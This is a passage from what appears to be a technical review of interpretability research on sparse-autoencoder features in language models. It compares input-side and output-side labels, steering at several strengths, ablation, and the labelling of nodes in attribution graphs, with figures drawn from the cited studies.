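To get the output score, they run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and amplify the feature by ten times the highest activation of any feature there. They find the token from ℓ that the model now ranks highest and calculate

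P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

where r is the token's rank, p is its probability and |V| is the size of the vocabulary. The output score S_out is P with the feature amplified minus P without.

The rank makes almost no difference to this score. Gemma 2's vocabulary has 256,000 tokens, and a token with a probability of 1% must rank in the top 100, which makes the term in brackets at least 0.9996. The output score is essentially the increase in the probability of one token from the list, so a feature that raised all 20 tokens to 4% each would score only about 0.04.

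Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, or 2,600 and 4,200 in total. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores close to zero. In the last third, input scores fell to nearly zero and output scores rose. Between these two regions, both scores were low. Most features had at least one score close to zero, and only a few scored high on both.

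### One list behind both scores

These results seem to show a handover from detectors to features that drive the output, with a gap in the middle. But both scores depend on the projected tokens in ℓ, and Arad and colleagues' own examples show how much difference this makes:

| Feature in Gemma-2 2B | Projected tokens include | Text when amplified repeats | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
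| Layer 8 | "primary" | "school" | 0.82 | 0.000005 |
| Layer 18 | "contact", "lenses" | "lenses" | 0.87 | 0.22 |
| Layer 22 | "hair" | "hair" | 0 | 0.81 |

Arad and colleagues present the layer 8 feature as a failure for steering, which is fair, since the model only repeated "school", and only at high strength. But they also observe that the model wrote as if the previous word had been "primary". This is a definite effect on the output, much like the effect of the invented neuron that fires on "Paris" and promotes "France". The output score is close to zero because it measures only tokens on the list, whose top entries are all forms of "primary".

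The layer 18 feature does something very similar, since "lenses" often follows "contact". It gets a much higher output score because "lenses" happens to be on its list. Arad and colleagues found that features with high input scores tend to make the model write words that often occur next to their top projected token, whether their output scores are high or low. One reason so few features score high on both measures may be that many detectors promote the next word, which is often missing from the list.

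The input score has a similar limitation. The layer 22 feature scores 0 because the tokens on which it fires most strongly are not on its list. Its trigger could still be easy to describe, since a feature that predicts "hair" would normally fire on the words before "hair", and these might have a lot in common. Voita and colleagues' "weather" feature is a clear detector, but it would probably also get a low input score because its output weights favour "patterns" and "conditions".

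High input scores in early layers may arise partly because Gemma 2 uses the same table of token vectors for input and output. Early in the network, the residual stream still contains much of the current token's starting vector. If an SAE feature reconstructs the starting vector for "primary", projecting it through the same table will return "primary", whatever later layers do with it. Arad and colleagues respond to the concern that projected tokens are unreadable in early layers by citing features in layers 0 and 1 with sensible token lists. One fires on the delta symbol in formulas and projects to forms of "delta". But a list can be readable because it repeats the tokens that activate the feature, and in that case it doesn't show how the feature affects the output.

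The fall in input scores with depth could still reflect a real change. If the model removes information about the current token's identity as it predicts the next token, SAEs in later layers will have less of that information to reconstruct. The falling scores would then reflect a shift from representing the current token to representing the next one. This claim is narrower than the claim that features shift from detecting inputs to acting on outputs, and the evidence for it seems better.

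Repeating the measurements on a model with separate input and output tables, such as Llama 3.1 8B, would help. Arad and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only residual stream features in Gemma 2. Transcoder features would also be a useful comparison because they read from one place and write to another. Their projected tokens are therefore less likely to match their triggers, even in the first layers. Their input scores could be low throughout the network even if their triggers were easy to describe.

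### Output effects from the first layer onwards

DAFI measures the effects of amplification directly instead of using the projected list. Liu and colleagues report describable effects as early as layer 0 of Gemma-2 2B. One feature there fires on "alone" and promotes "horrible", "cruel" and "terrible". Another fires on filenames and promotes file operations and formats, including "open", "sort" and "docx".

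The results for 50 features in each of five layers were as follows. The input scores here are DAFI's own, which test a written description on new prompts, and are calculated from the averages that Liu and colleagues report:

| Layer | Input score, first draft | Input score, final | Output score, first draft | Output score, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 96% | 23% | 68% |
| 6 | 82% | 94% | 31% | 71% |
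| 12 | 82% | 92% | 28% | 66% |
| 18 | 80% | 91% | 34% | 72% |
| 24 | 79% | 94% | 47% | 70% |

In the first drafts, input scores fall and output scores rise with depth, roughly as expected. After revision, the trend in output scores disappears and input scores are above 90% in every layer. The token-change method, which makes only one attempt, shows a similar trend to the first drafts, averaging 11% in layer 0 and 46% in layer 24 on 20 features per layer. Depth therefore seems to affect how hard it is to find a good description more than whether one exists.

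DAFI's output score doesn't measure how large an effect is. It divides by the total rise in the logits of the most promoted tokens, so a feature that barely changes the output can score as high as one that dominates it. Arad and colleagues' score, by contrast, depends on how probable a token becomes. Late features may well push particular words to high probability while early ones make small but coherent changes, in which case both sets of results would be right. Measuring both the size and the coherence of each effect could settle this.

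The connection between trigger and effect was clearest near the output, in layer 24, where judges rated it 4.28 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.86 to 3.94 in the other layers. Layer 24 also had the highest share of features that passed all three of DAFI's tests, at 90%, while layers 6 and 12 had the lowest, at 74%. One might have expected the triggers of late features to look less relevant if effects alone described those features well.

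Liu and colleagues also tested 20 features in each of five layers of Qwen3-1.7B, using an agent that started with repairs saved from its work on Gemma. Input scores were about 89% in layer 0, 70% in layer 7, 71% in layer 14, 78% in layer 21 and 92% in layer 27. Output scores ranged from 33% in layer 7 to 61% in layer 27. Layer 27 scored highest on both, which doesn't fit a simple shift from input-tuned to output-tuned features. The samples are too small to support firm conclusions about differences between neighbouring layers, but triggers were clearly harder to describe in the middle of the network than at either end. This measurement doesn't use projected tokens, so the difficulty with middle layers can't result only from how Arad and colleagues defined their scores.

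### What middle-layer features are for

Arad and colleagues suggest that features in the gap play intermediate roles, neither closely tied to the input nor strongly promoting an output. A feature that responds to a topic or phrase and acts mainly on later features should have low scores. The tourism feature that Liu and colleagues found in layer 12 of 26 is a possible example. It would score close to zero on both measures if its projected tokens included neither the words that trigger it nor the resorts it promotes, even though what triggers it and what it promotes can each be described in a few words.

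Lad and colleagues call this part of the network "feature engineering". They note that in these layers, classifiers trained on the model's activations rapidly get better at identifying facts about place and time, while the model makes little visible progress towards its prediction. They measure that progress by projecting the residual stream onto the vocabulary after each layer, which could miss information that later layers are about to use. They also cite experiments in which steering for sentiment and truthfulness worked best in these same layers. Features in the middle layers can therefore have large effects on what the model writes, even if their projected tokens don't show those effects.

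Deleting a whole middle layer does little harm, which suggests that few middle layers are indispensable on their own. The features in those layers may still matter, however. Lad and colleagues attribute the robustness to redundancy, because the residual stream gives information many paths around any one layer. If so, removing one path at a time would understate what each contributes, as it can when experimenters silence one of several brain areas that carry the same signal.

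DAFI's method is the most direct of several ways to describe such features. It is slow, but its output score in layer 12 was only slightly lower than elsewhere. The Jacobian lens takes less compute to use once someone has calculated it for a layer, and it gives its most useful results in the middle of the network. Researchers could also use it to recalculate Arad and colleagues' output score, with the lens's top 20 tokens in place of the projected ones. If middle-layer scores rose sharply, the gap would be mostly a product of vocabulary projection. If they stayed low, these features probably have effects that no short list of tokens can capture.

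A description of such features would have to name the parts of the model they influence. "Turns off a particular attention head in layer 5" is a good output-side explanation of Gurnee and colleagues' neuron, even though it doesn't refer to tokens. It becomes more informative once we know what the head does, just as Lehky and Sejnowski could read projective fields because they knew what the output units did.

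One could label a language model's features backwards, starting with late features that promote recognisable tokens and describing each earlier feature by the later ones it drives. Transcoders would help, since their weights give the direct connections between features. But mistakes in the late labels would carry over to the earlier ones, and a feature that drives dozens of unrelated features might still have no short description.

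## How far a feature's effect depends on strength and context

Later layers respond to the whole residual stream, so a feature's effect can depend on how strongly the feature is active and on what else the stream contains. An output-side label, however, describes the feature as having a single effect.

The invented neuron that promotes "France" can show how strength matters. In the extended example, a later neuron starts to fire when the second number in the stream exceeds 1. It subtracts the excess from the logit of "France" and adds it to the logit of "the". Suppose that the stream holds (0, 0, 1) and we add increasing amounts to the second number:

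| Amount added | Logit of "France" | Logit of "the" | Probability of "France" | Probability of "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 21% | 58% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 42% | 42% |
| 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 17% | 77% |

A small push makes "France" more likely, but a larger push in the same direction makes it less likely than it was with no push. A researcher who tried only one strength would label the effect "France" or "the", depending on the strength.

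### Early measurements in Claude

After the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects of steering 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology, using steering factors from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed close to normal for all 29 features. Outside this "sweet spot" it dropped sharply, and at the extremes the model sometimes became unusable. The team tried only nine factors, so the limits are approximate. If a factor of 5 means five times a feature's maximum activation, as in Templeton and colleagues' work, the Golden Gate demonstration was well outside this range, at ten times the maximum.

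Some features had unexpected effects even at moderate strengths. Moving the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the model's choice of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration.

The team calls these off-target effects, but some may only show that a label is too narrow. For example, "socially conservative positions" might describe the effects of the anti-abortion feature quite well. The scores were also noisy because the team sampled only ten answers per question. In addition, the team applied steering to the question as well as the answer, which could have changed how the model processed the question. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), written at the same time, reports similar observations.

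### One feature at five strengths

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, point out that researchers usually check a label by steering one feature at one strength. They treat this as a single cell of a larger table, the steering grid. Its rows are kinds of intervention: steering one feature, several features together, or a random direction. Its columns are values of the coefficient c in

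h_steered = h + c ŵ

where h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and ŵ is the feature's decoder direction, scaled to length 1. To steer several features together, they add up the scaled directions and multiply the sum by c. The steering applies at every token, including those of the prompt.

They tested a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that they had labelled "AI self-disclaimer", because the answers that activated it most often began with the model denying that it had personal thoughts or emotions. They asked the model eight questions about its identity, such as whether it was sentient, and collected 12 answers to each at every strength:

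| Coefficient | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers flagged as broken | Word diversity compared with baseline | Answers with intact wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 10.4% | 0.58 | 29% |
| −500 | 72.9% | 0% | 0.94 | 90% |
| 0 | 87.5% | 0% | 1.00 | 93% |
| +500 | 34.4% | 0% | 0.46 | 13% |
| +1000 | 0% | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |

Word diversity is the number of different words in an answer divided by its total number of words. An answer counts as intact if it repeats no five-word sequence and its word diversity is at least 60%.

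Amplification made disclaimers much rarer, although the label suggests they should have become more common, or at least no less common, since the rate was already 87.5%. At +500 the model often wrote like a contemplative philosopher, and one answer described it as "deep in contemplation and introspection". Words typical of introspection rose from 0.62 to 15.2 per hundred.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes the feature's behaviour at one range of strengths, and that the contemplative voice is another form of the same direction. The evidence from Qwen is mixed. Something else clearly replaced the disclaimers, but only 12 of the 96 answers at +500 were intact, and most of the others began repeating phrases. The 0% at +1000 is weak evidence of the feature's meaning, because the model was no longer writing coherent answers.

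Two other Qwen features served as comparisons, both measured by the share of answers containing words such as "consciousness" and "existence". For a feature labelled "humans creating art", this share rose from 0% at −1000 to 50% at baseline and 98.6% at +500, then fell to 91.7% at +1000. A single description of its effect works across nearly the whole range. For a feature labelled "metaphysical questions", the share fell from 51.4% at +500 to 1.4% at +1000. However, 88.9% of the answers at +1000 were loops or strings of unrelated words, so the fall is weak evidence of another change of effect.

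The result was cleaner in Gemma-2 2B's chat version, where a feature with a similar label had its unexpected effect under suppression. At −200, the share of answers in which the model mostly called itself "we" rose from 5.6% to 100%. Word diversity was 0.98 of the baseline, and 88.9% of the answers were intact. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen describe the "we" voice as replacing the disclaimer, but most answers had both. A reader could have predicted from the label that suppression would reduce disclaimers, but not that it would change the pronoun.

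Amplifying one feature in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct makes the model write about science and AI capabilities, but this effect appeared abruptly as the coefficient increased. In answers to three practical requests (a soup recipe, how an engine works and how to change a tyre), vocabulary from these topics never appeared at coefficients up to +5. At +10 it appeared in 50% to 80% of the answers, depending on the request, and the answers remained as varied as normal. A test at +5 would have suggested that the feature had no effect on such requests.

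### Why broken text can pass for a new effect

At a strength of +500, the text Qwen generated had less than half its normal variety, yet the usual check flagged none of it. The check only flags answers that are shorter than 20 characters, repeat a word six times in a row, or repeat a character 21 times in a row. It therefore misses text that keeps returning to the same phrase with other words in between.

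Another common check is how improbable the steered text is under the unsteered model, measured by its average negative log-probability per token. This check can favor repetitive text, which is easy to predict and so scores low, over a coherent change of voice, which is unexpected by definition. The disclaimer feature's text at +500 scored 6.8 times the baseline, while text from another feature, which was single words separated by commas, scored only 1.3 times the baseline.

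This second feature was the only one flagged when Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened 50 Qwen features for further changes of effect. Under a rule they had fixed in advance, a feature was flagged if words typical of its normal answers became at least 30 percentage points less common than at their peak while the text passed both of the usual checks. They applied the rule to 12,000 answers and rejected the one candidate on inspection.

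The null result doesn't show that changes of effect are rare. In Qwen, amplification strong enough to change the model's style also made its text repetitive, so there was little chance of finding a coherent alternative. The rule also couldn't have detected the disclaimer feature, whose typical words became more common at +500. A second screen looked for any large change in the nouns the model used. Of the 79 cases that passed a stricter coherence check, language-model judges rejected the top ten as degenerate. These would include the disclaimer feature at +500, the study's main Qwen example, which ranked second. No one has run the screen on Gemma or Llama, where the text stays coherent at the strengths that matter, so how often labels miss a second effect is unknown.

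Word diversity is a useful additional measure, but it also misses some problems. In one Qwen condition, it was 95% of the baseline even though the usual check flagged 30.6% of the answers. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also did not have people rate the text, so they set the threshold for intact wording by their own judgement.

### Making strengths comparable

The same steering coefficient can be large relative to one model's activations and small relative to another's. At the layers Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered, the residual stream had an average length of about 1,577 in Qwen, 772 in Gemma and 35 in Llama, so they used coefficients up to 1,000, 400 and 10 respectively. Other researchers express strength as a multiple of the feature's highest observed activation, which relates it to the values the feature reaches in ordinary use. But two features set to twice their maximum activation can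 still change the output by very different amounts.

A more direct method is to fix how far steering moves the model's predictions, usually measured by KL divergence:

KL = Σ_v p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

Here p(v) is the probability of token v with steering and q(v) is the probability without it. The sum is 0 if the distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. To compare features, one adjusts each feature's coefficient until the divergence reaches the same target. Gur-Arieh and colleagues averaged the divergence over the next token of several open-ended prompts and used targets of 0.25 and 0.5.

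*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) shows why this adjustment matters. In its interventions, the divergence rose almost linearly as the multiplier increased from 5 to 20, but the slope differed by a factor of five between cases. Interventions that also ablated more features had steeper slopes. In 30 observations, no intervention succeeded once the divergence reached 12, so a very high value is also a warning that steering has disrupted the output too much.

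The steering strength should be set on different text from the text used for the test. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) chooses strengths on development examples and leaves them unchanged for the test. It also runs both the steered and unsteered models through the same sparse network, so that the network's reconstruction errors don't count as an effect of the feature.

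Two interventions with the same KL divergence can still have different effects. In the example at the start of this section, adding 1 and adding 2.5 both give a divergence of about 0.11, but adding 1 promotes "France" and adding 2.5 promotes "the". Averaging over prompts can also hide that a feature has no effect on most prompts and a large effect on a few. Matching divergence makes comparisons between features fairer, but describing a feature's effect still requires testing it at several strengths.

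### Suppressing several features together

Steering one feature at a time can also miss effects that appear only in combination. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested the Qwen disclaimer feature and two others, labelled "philosophy of mind" and "wonder/cosmos". At a coefficient of −500, suppressing any one of them left ordinary tasks such as recipes intact. When all three were suppressed together, the model wrote recipes with headings and lists in the right places but put invented codes such as "Vc. 100+" where the ingredients or quantities should be. Its explanation of a car engine kept repeating "high-pressure".

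Steering three features at −500 is a larger push than steering one at −500. The directions are nearly perpendicular, and their sum has a length of 1.91, so the total push is about 955. A fairer comparison is therefore with a single direction at about −1000, which changes the length and direction of the residual stream by nearly the same amount. The team counted how many answers contained placeholder codes:

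| Intervention in Qwen | Answers with placeholder codes | Answers flagged by the usual check |
|---|---|---|
| The three features together, −500 | 7 of 72 | 4.2% |
| The philosophy feature alone, −1000 | 1 of 90 | 4.4% |
| 50 random directions, −1000 | 6 of 2,400 | 8.5% |
| Five sets of three unrelated features, −500 | 0 of 360 | 8.3% to 54.2% |

The placeholder codes were clearly more common with these three features than with random directions or unrelated features, and the size of the push can't explain the difference. The difference from the philosophy feature alone is less certain, because the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The other interventions also caused damage, and the unrelated features triggered the usual check more often. The experiment therefore shows that these three features cause a particular kind of damage, but not that they cause the most damage.

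Results from the other models give only partial support. In Gemma, amplifying three features together at +200 each broke 58.3% of the answers to practical requests, compared with 1.7% for random directions of matched size. One of the features alone broke none at +200 but 38.9% at +400. The combined push from all three was about 345, so its larger size might explain much of the difference between amplifying three features and amplifying one at +200. In Llama, suppressing three features together broke 20.8% of the answers, not clearly more than the 12.5% broken by suppressing one of them with an equal push.

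The evidence does not fully support Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's conclusion that the Qwen features can substitute for one another but that the model needs at least one of them to fill a recipe with sensible content. They chose these features because they are much more active in answers to introspective questions than in recipes. Subtracting a fixed amount at every token can also push a feature far below zero, so the damage may come from this unusual state rather than from losing something the model normally uses to write recipes. Ablating all three features wherever they are active would better test whether the model needs them.

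### What ablation can miss

Ablation avoids pushing features below zero, but it can miss the effects of redundant features. If two features carry the same information and either is enough to produce the output, ablating only one doesn't change that output. Silencing one brain area at a time has the same weakness.

Later layers can also compensate for an ablation without carrying a copy of the information. In the extended "France" example, the first neuron adds 3 to the logit of "France" after "Paris", and the later neuron responds by subtracting 2, leaving 1. If we ablate the first neuron, the later neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls only from 1 to 0. If we also held the later neuron at its original activation, the logit would fall by 3. Both measurements are correct, but the drop of 1 is the effect of removing the first neuron from the running model, while the drop of 3 is that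 neuron's direct contribution to the logit.

Ablating groups of features can reveal roles that single ablations miss. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for features of Gemma-2 2B that were active at the end of at least 90% of the prompts for a given task. In one task, the prompt assigned labels to sets of random words, and the model had to give the right label when a set reappeared among other words. Ablating nine such features together reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other features with similar activity reduced it only to 93.6% on average.

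The team repeated this for four tasks and three kinds of SAE. Accuracy dropped by 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points, always more than the average drop in the control group. This is stronger evidence of a shared role than the placeholder recipes, because the features were active in the task and the researchers only removed existing activity. The result doesn't show that every feature in a group was necessary. Comparing the group's effect with the effects of ablating its members one at a time would show how much they overlap.

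### The same feature in different contexts

Hoang and colleagues also measured how much a single feature's effect varies between prompts. They ablated the feature in each context where it was active and recorded the change in every token's logit. Ablation always changes the residual stream along the same direction, by an amount that depends on the feature's activation. If the logit changes point in different directions, later processing must cause the difference.

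They compare the changes by their average cosine similarity:

C = average of cos(Δ_i, Δ_j) over all pairs of contexts i and j

where Δ_i is the list of logit changes in context i. A value near 1 means that ablation has the same kind of effect everywhere, whatever its size. If it mainly lowers "France" in one prompt and "Japan" in another, the cosine for that pair is close to 0. If it lowers "France" in one and raises it by as much in the other, the cosine is −1, and averaging the two changes would suggest that the feature does nothing. Token change averages logit changes in the same way, so it could miss such a feature.

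Few features had one consistent direction of effect in any of the three kinds of SAE. Hoang and colleagues distinguish "value-like" features, which are tied to stable information such as a city's country, from "pointer-like" features, which support an operation on whatever the prompt contains. The effects of value-like features were more often limited to a few directions, though usually more than one, while those of pointer-like features were mostly scattered.

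A feature can promote different tokens in different prompts and still have a simple description. In one task, the model sees a sequence of random words followed by another word, such as "enlarged", and has to write that word when the sequence returns. The correct word changes from prompt to prompt, so some scatter is inevitable. A feature that helps with this copying should promote a different token each time, and a list of its average changes would look like noise. "Promotes the word that followed this sequence earlier" would describe all of these effects. The result, which comes from one layer of one model, is therefore a serious problem for labels that list tokens, but less so for labels that describe what a feature does with its context.

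*Many Are My Names* found more consistent effects by judging whole passages. Its team steered features of Gemma 3 4B in both directions while the model answered as an assistant, played a role or told a story. Many features had a recognisable effect in most of these settings, such as making the text more formal or introducing animals. But the team kept only features with a clear effect in at least two of the six combinations of setting and direction, which biases the sample towards consistent features.

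Even for these features, the effect can depend on which tokens are steered. Four features in layer 9 make the model step out of a role and comment on the task as an assistant. Three of them did this even after the model had begun to reply in character, but only if the steering covered at least part of a later user message, not just the model's own words.

Testing every feature in every likely context would take a lot of computation. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to predict, before any steering, how stable a feature's effect will be across contexts and how far it will spread to other features. Reliable predictions would help researchers decide which features to test more thoroughly.

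### What an output-side label should state

A useful output-side label should state whether the researcher amplified or suppressed the feature, how strongly, and in what contexts. Suppressing a feature doesn't always have the opposite effect to amplifying it. Gemma's disclaimer feature produced the "we" voice at −200 but left the disclaimer rate unchanged at +200. The strength should come with its KL divergence or a multiple of the feature's maximum activation, because a coefficient alone means little outside one layer of one model. The label should also state whether the researcher ablated, clamped or added to the feature, at which tokens, and whether other features changed at the same time.

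For the Gemma feature, such a label might read: "Subtracting 200 times the unit direction at every token makes the model refer to itself as 'we' when asked about its interests, and reduces the share of answers with disclaimers from 97% to 61%. Subtracting 400 times the unit direction makes the text repetitive." This label is much longer than "AI self-disclaimer", but someone could use it to predict the result of a particular experiment.

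Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen needed about half an hour on a laptop for a sweep of some 600 answers. At that rate, running one sweep for each of the 16,000 features in a small SAE would take about 11 months, so researchers will have measured the effect of most features in only one condition. Recording that condition alongside the label takes almost no effort and lets readers see when they are relying on the label outside the tested range.

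## Labelling nodes in attribution graphs: detection or "say X"

An attribution graph maps how features influenced one another and the model's answer on a single prompt. Researchers label some of the graph's nodes by what the features detect, such as "Texas", and others by what they promote, such as "say Austin". Someone reading the graph relies on dozens of these labels at once, whereas someone steering with one feature can first test its label at several steering strengths.

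### Nodes, edges and frozen attention

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build these graphs from a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. They replace the model's MLP neurons with these features. For a given prompt, they add back whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, so the result gives exactly the same output as the original model. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token position takes from the others, and the divisors the model uses to rescale the residual stream.

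With these frozen, the direct influence of one feature on another is linear. The edge from feature s to a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up all the direct routes from the decoder directions of s to the encoder direction of t, including routes through attention heads. The edges into t add up to its score, and t fires if that score is high enough.

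In the extended "France" example, the first neuron has an activation of 1 on "Paris" and adds 3 to the later neuron's input, so the edge between them is 3. The first neuron also has an edge of 3 to the logit of "France". The later neuron has an edge of −2 to the logit of "France" and an edge of 2 to the logit of "the".

Besides features, the nodes include the prompt's tokens, the likely next tokens and the reconstruction errors, which nobody can interpret. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the team prunes the graph. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

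All the edges come from the model's weights and activations, so a bad label can't change them. But without labels, a reader learns only that one numbered feature increased another's activation. Labels also help researchers decide which nodes to group into a "supernode". They then intervene on each supernode as a unit, so a label can affect which experiment they run. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatically written labels, but generally found human ones more reliable.

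### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin" with 98% probability. It might have memorised a connection between Dallas and Austin, or it might first identify the state and then its capital.

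The team looked at the passages that activate each feature, the tokens it most strongly promotes, and its place in the graph. Four of the resulting groups show how the evidence differed:

| Group | Kind of label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| capital | Detection | Some features fire most strongly on the word "capital", and others on the same idea in several languages |
| Texas | Detection | The features fire in various contexts related to Texas, and none is specific to Dallas or Austin |
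| say a capital | "Say X" | Some features promote the names of capitals, and one often fires just before such a name |
| say Austin | "Say X" | One feature fires on landmarks in central Texas, but the token it promotes most is "Austin" |

In the graph, the "Dallas" features activate the "Texas" features, with some help from features for the word "state". Separately, the "capital" features activate the "say a capital" features. "Texas" and "say a capital" both raise the logit of "Austin", partly directly and partly through "say Austin". The graph also has a shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin", which is closer to a memorised connection than the two-step route through "Texas".

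Lindsey and colleagues tested this account on the original model by setting each group to −2 times its normal activation. Suppressing "Dallas" reduced the activation of "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected. The model then gave other state capitals, mainly Albany (34%) and Sacramento (33%). Suppressing "say a capital" made the model give something other than a capital, which is consistent with the group's label.

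They also replaced Texas with other places. On a similar prompt about Oakland, they found a group of "California" features. When they suppressed "Texas" in the Dallas prompt and activated "California", the model answered "Sacramento" with a probability of 97%. Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta". Features for British Columbia, China and the Byzantine Empire produced "Victoria", "Beijing" and "Constantinople", but they had to activate these at a multiple of 8, compared with 2 for the US states.

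The replacements are good evidence for the intermediate step, because each one changed the answer to the capital of the new place. The team chose its labels and groups before measuring any effects, so it couldn't adjust them to fit the results. The effects on other features are weaker evidence, because the method holds activations at their edited values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that direct effects before that layer match the graph. The team therefore gives most weight to changes in the model's answer. It says its graphs give satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried, and it chose the Dallas example from those successes.

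### The same graph with trigger labels

If someone labelled every node only by the text that activates it, the "say Austin" feature that fires on landmarks would become "central Texas landmarks". The path would then run from Dallas to Texas to central Texas landmarks to Austin, and a reader might conclude, without any support from the experiments, that the model recalls places near the capital before naming it.

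The label could also make the intervention results misleading. A feature called "central Texas landmarks" seems to belong in the "Texas" group. If it were put there, suppressing "Texas" would also suppress a feature that directly promotes "Austin", and the model could stop answering "Austin" even if it never used the state as an intermediate step. The replacement test would have the same problem if the "California" group included features that promote "Sacramento". Keeping the "say X" features separate allows these experiments to test whether the model uses the state.

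A trigger label would cause a different mistake in the "say a capital" group. One feature in the group fires most strongly on lists of US states and their capitals. Labelling it "lists of states and capitals" would make the graph look like evidence that the model had memorised such a list. But the feature promotes the capitals of countries more strongly than those of US states, so its effect is broader than that label suggests.

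Labelling every feature by the tokens it promotes would not have worked either. Another feature in the group often fires just before names such as Paris, Warsaw and Canberra, which is why the team included it, but its strongest direct outputs seem unrelated to capitals. Firing before a word is weaker evidence of an output role, since a feature can do so without promoting the word. Suppressing the whole group doesn't show whether this feature has an output role, because the other features could account for the effect.

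Ameisen and colleagues made a mistake of this kind themselves when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They took one feature to represent sums ending in 5, based on what came next in the texts that activated it. They then checked every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that the feature responded only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. It did not respond to other sums ending in 5, such as 7 + 8.

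A little algebra shows why the model needs the narrower kind of feature. If a feature's score f is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, then

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If the feature fires on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so at least one term on the right must be positive. The feature would then also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which don't add up to 5. A general feature for a sum therefore needs an intermediate step, which features such as the one for 6 and 9 provide. The mistaken label would have merged the two steps into one. The team could correct the label because addition has few possible inputs, but no one can check every passage that might activate a feature for refusing harmful requests.

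### Automating the choice

Some automatic methods now give the labeller both input-side and output-side evidence. Neuronpedia has label types that use only activations and others that add the tokens a feature most promotes. A label of the second type describes a feature in layer 27 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as 'say "ography"'. The beginnings of "photography" and "bibliography" have little in common, so a label based only on the text that activates the feature would probably be less useful here.

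A labeller given a feature's promoted tokens also needs guidance on when to rely on them. Lindsey and colleagues warn that these tokens often matter little for features in earlier layers, so any method that writes "say X" whenever the tokens look coherent will mislabel some features. They therefore also look at a feature's place in the graph before calling it an output feature.

Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, makes the choice with fixed rules. Starting from a graph for Gemma-2 2B, the method selects the most influential features. A language model then proposes relevant concepts and writes "probe prompts", which keep the original sentence structure but change its content, for example from Texas to California. The method records which token in each probe activates each feature most and assigns features to these classes:

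- **Semantic, single word:** the strongest activation falls on the same content word in at least 80% of the probes.
- **Semantic, concept:** the feature responds to related content words, or is in layer 3 or earlier.
- **Relationship:** activation is spread over much of the sentence, with a median sparsity score below 0.45.
- **Say X:** the strongest activation falls on words such as "is" and "the" in at least half the probes, does so with a consistency of at least 0.90, and the feature is in layer 7 or later.

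The method names a "say X" node after a nearby content word. If a feature peaks on "is" in "the capital is Austin", the method looks ahead to "Austin" and names the feature "Say (Austin)". One feature in layer 20 peaks on "is" and "the" in various contexts and fires most strongly just before "capital", so the method names it "Say (capital)".

None of these rules uses the feature's effect on the output. "Say X" in this scheme means that a feature fires on a function word before X, which is the kind of evidence that led Ameisen and colleagues to the wrong label for the addition feature. For the word "of", the written rules even look backwards, so a feature that peaks there in "capital of Texas" would be "Say (capital)", although the model has already written that word. (The program actually looks forward, which Birardi lists as a bug, but it seems the better choice for a feature meant to promote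 what comes next.)

Birardi also tested whether features from the Dallas prompt behaved in a corresponding way on the Oakland prompt. Of 39 features, 25 did, with a mean layer of 6.3, while the other 14 had a mean layer of 16.4. The second figure is the mean for all the features that failed to transfer, although the paper's abstract reports it for "say X" features. Most of the 14 were "say X" features, which the rules exclude from the first layers. A "say Austin" feature should be inactive when the answer is Sacramento, but a "Dallas" detector should also be inactive when the prompt doesn't mention Dallas. Failure to transfer therefore can't distinguish a feature that promotes an answer from one that detects a name.

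On a prompt about Michael Jordan, Birardi compared these groups with clusters of features that had similar activations on the original prompt. The share of features in a group that peaked on the group's most common token was 0.425, against 0.183 for the clusters. The average similarity of activation patterns was 0.762 within groups and 0.130 within clusters. But the rules sort features by how they respond to the probes, so similar responses within a group are not surprising. The comparison also measures the consistency of the groups rather than the accuracy of their labels, and it covers only one prompt.

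The paper reports no ablation or steering and leaves both for future work. (The similarly titled *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* does report interventions.) For now, the probe-prompting labels seem best suited to a first pass at labelling. Birardi estimates that the method takes 10 to 20 minutes for a prompt that would take an experienced person about two hours.

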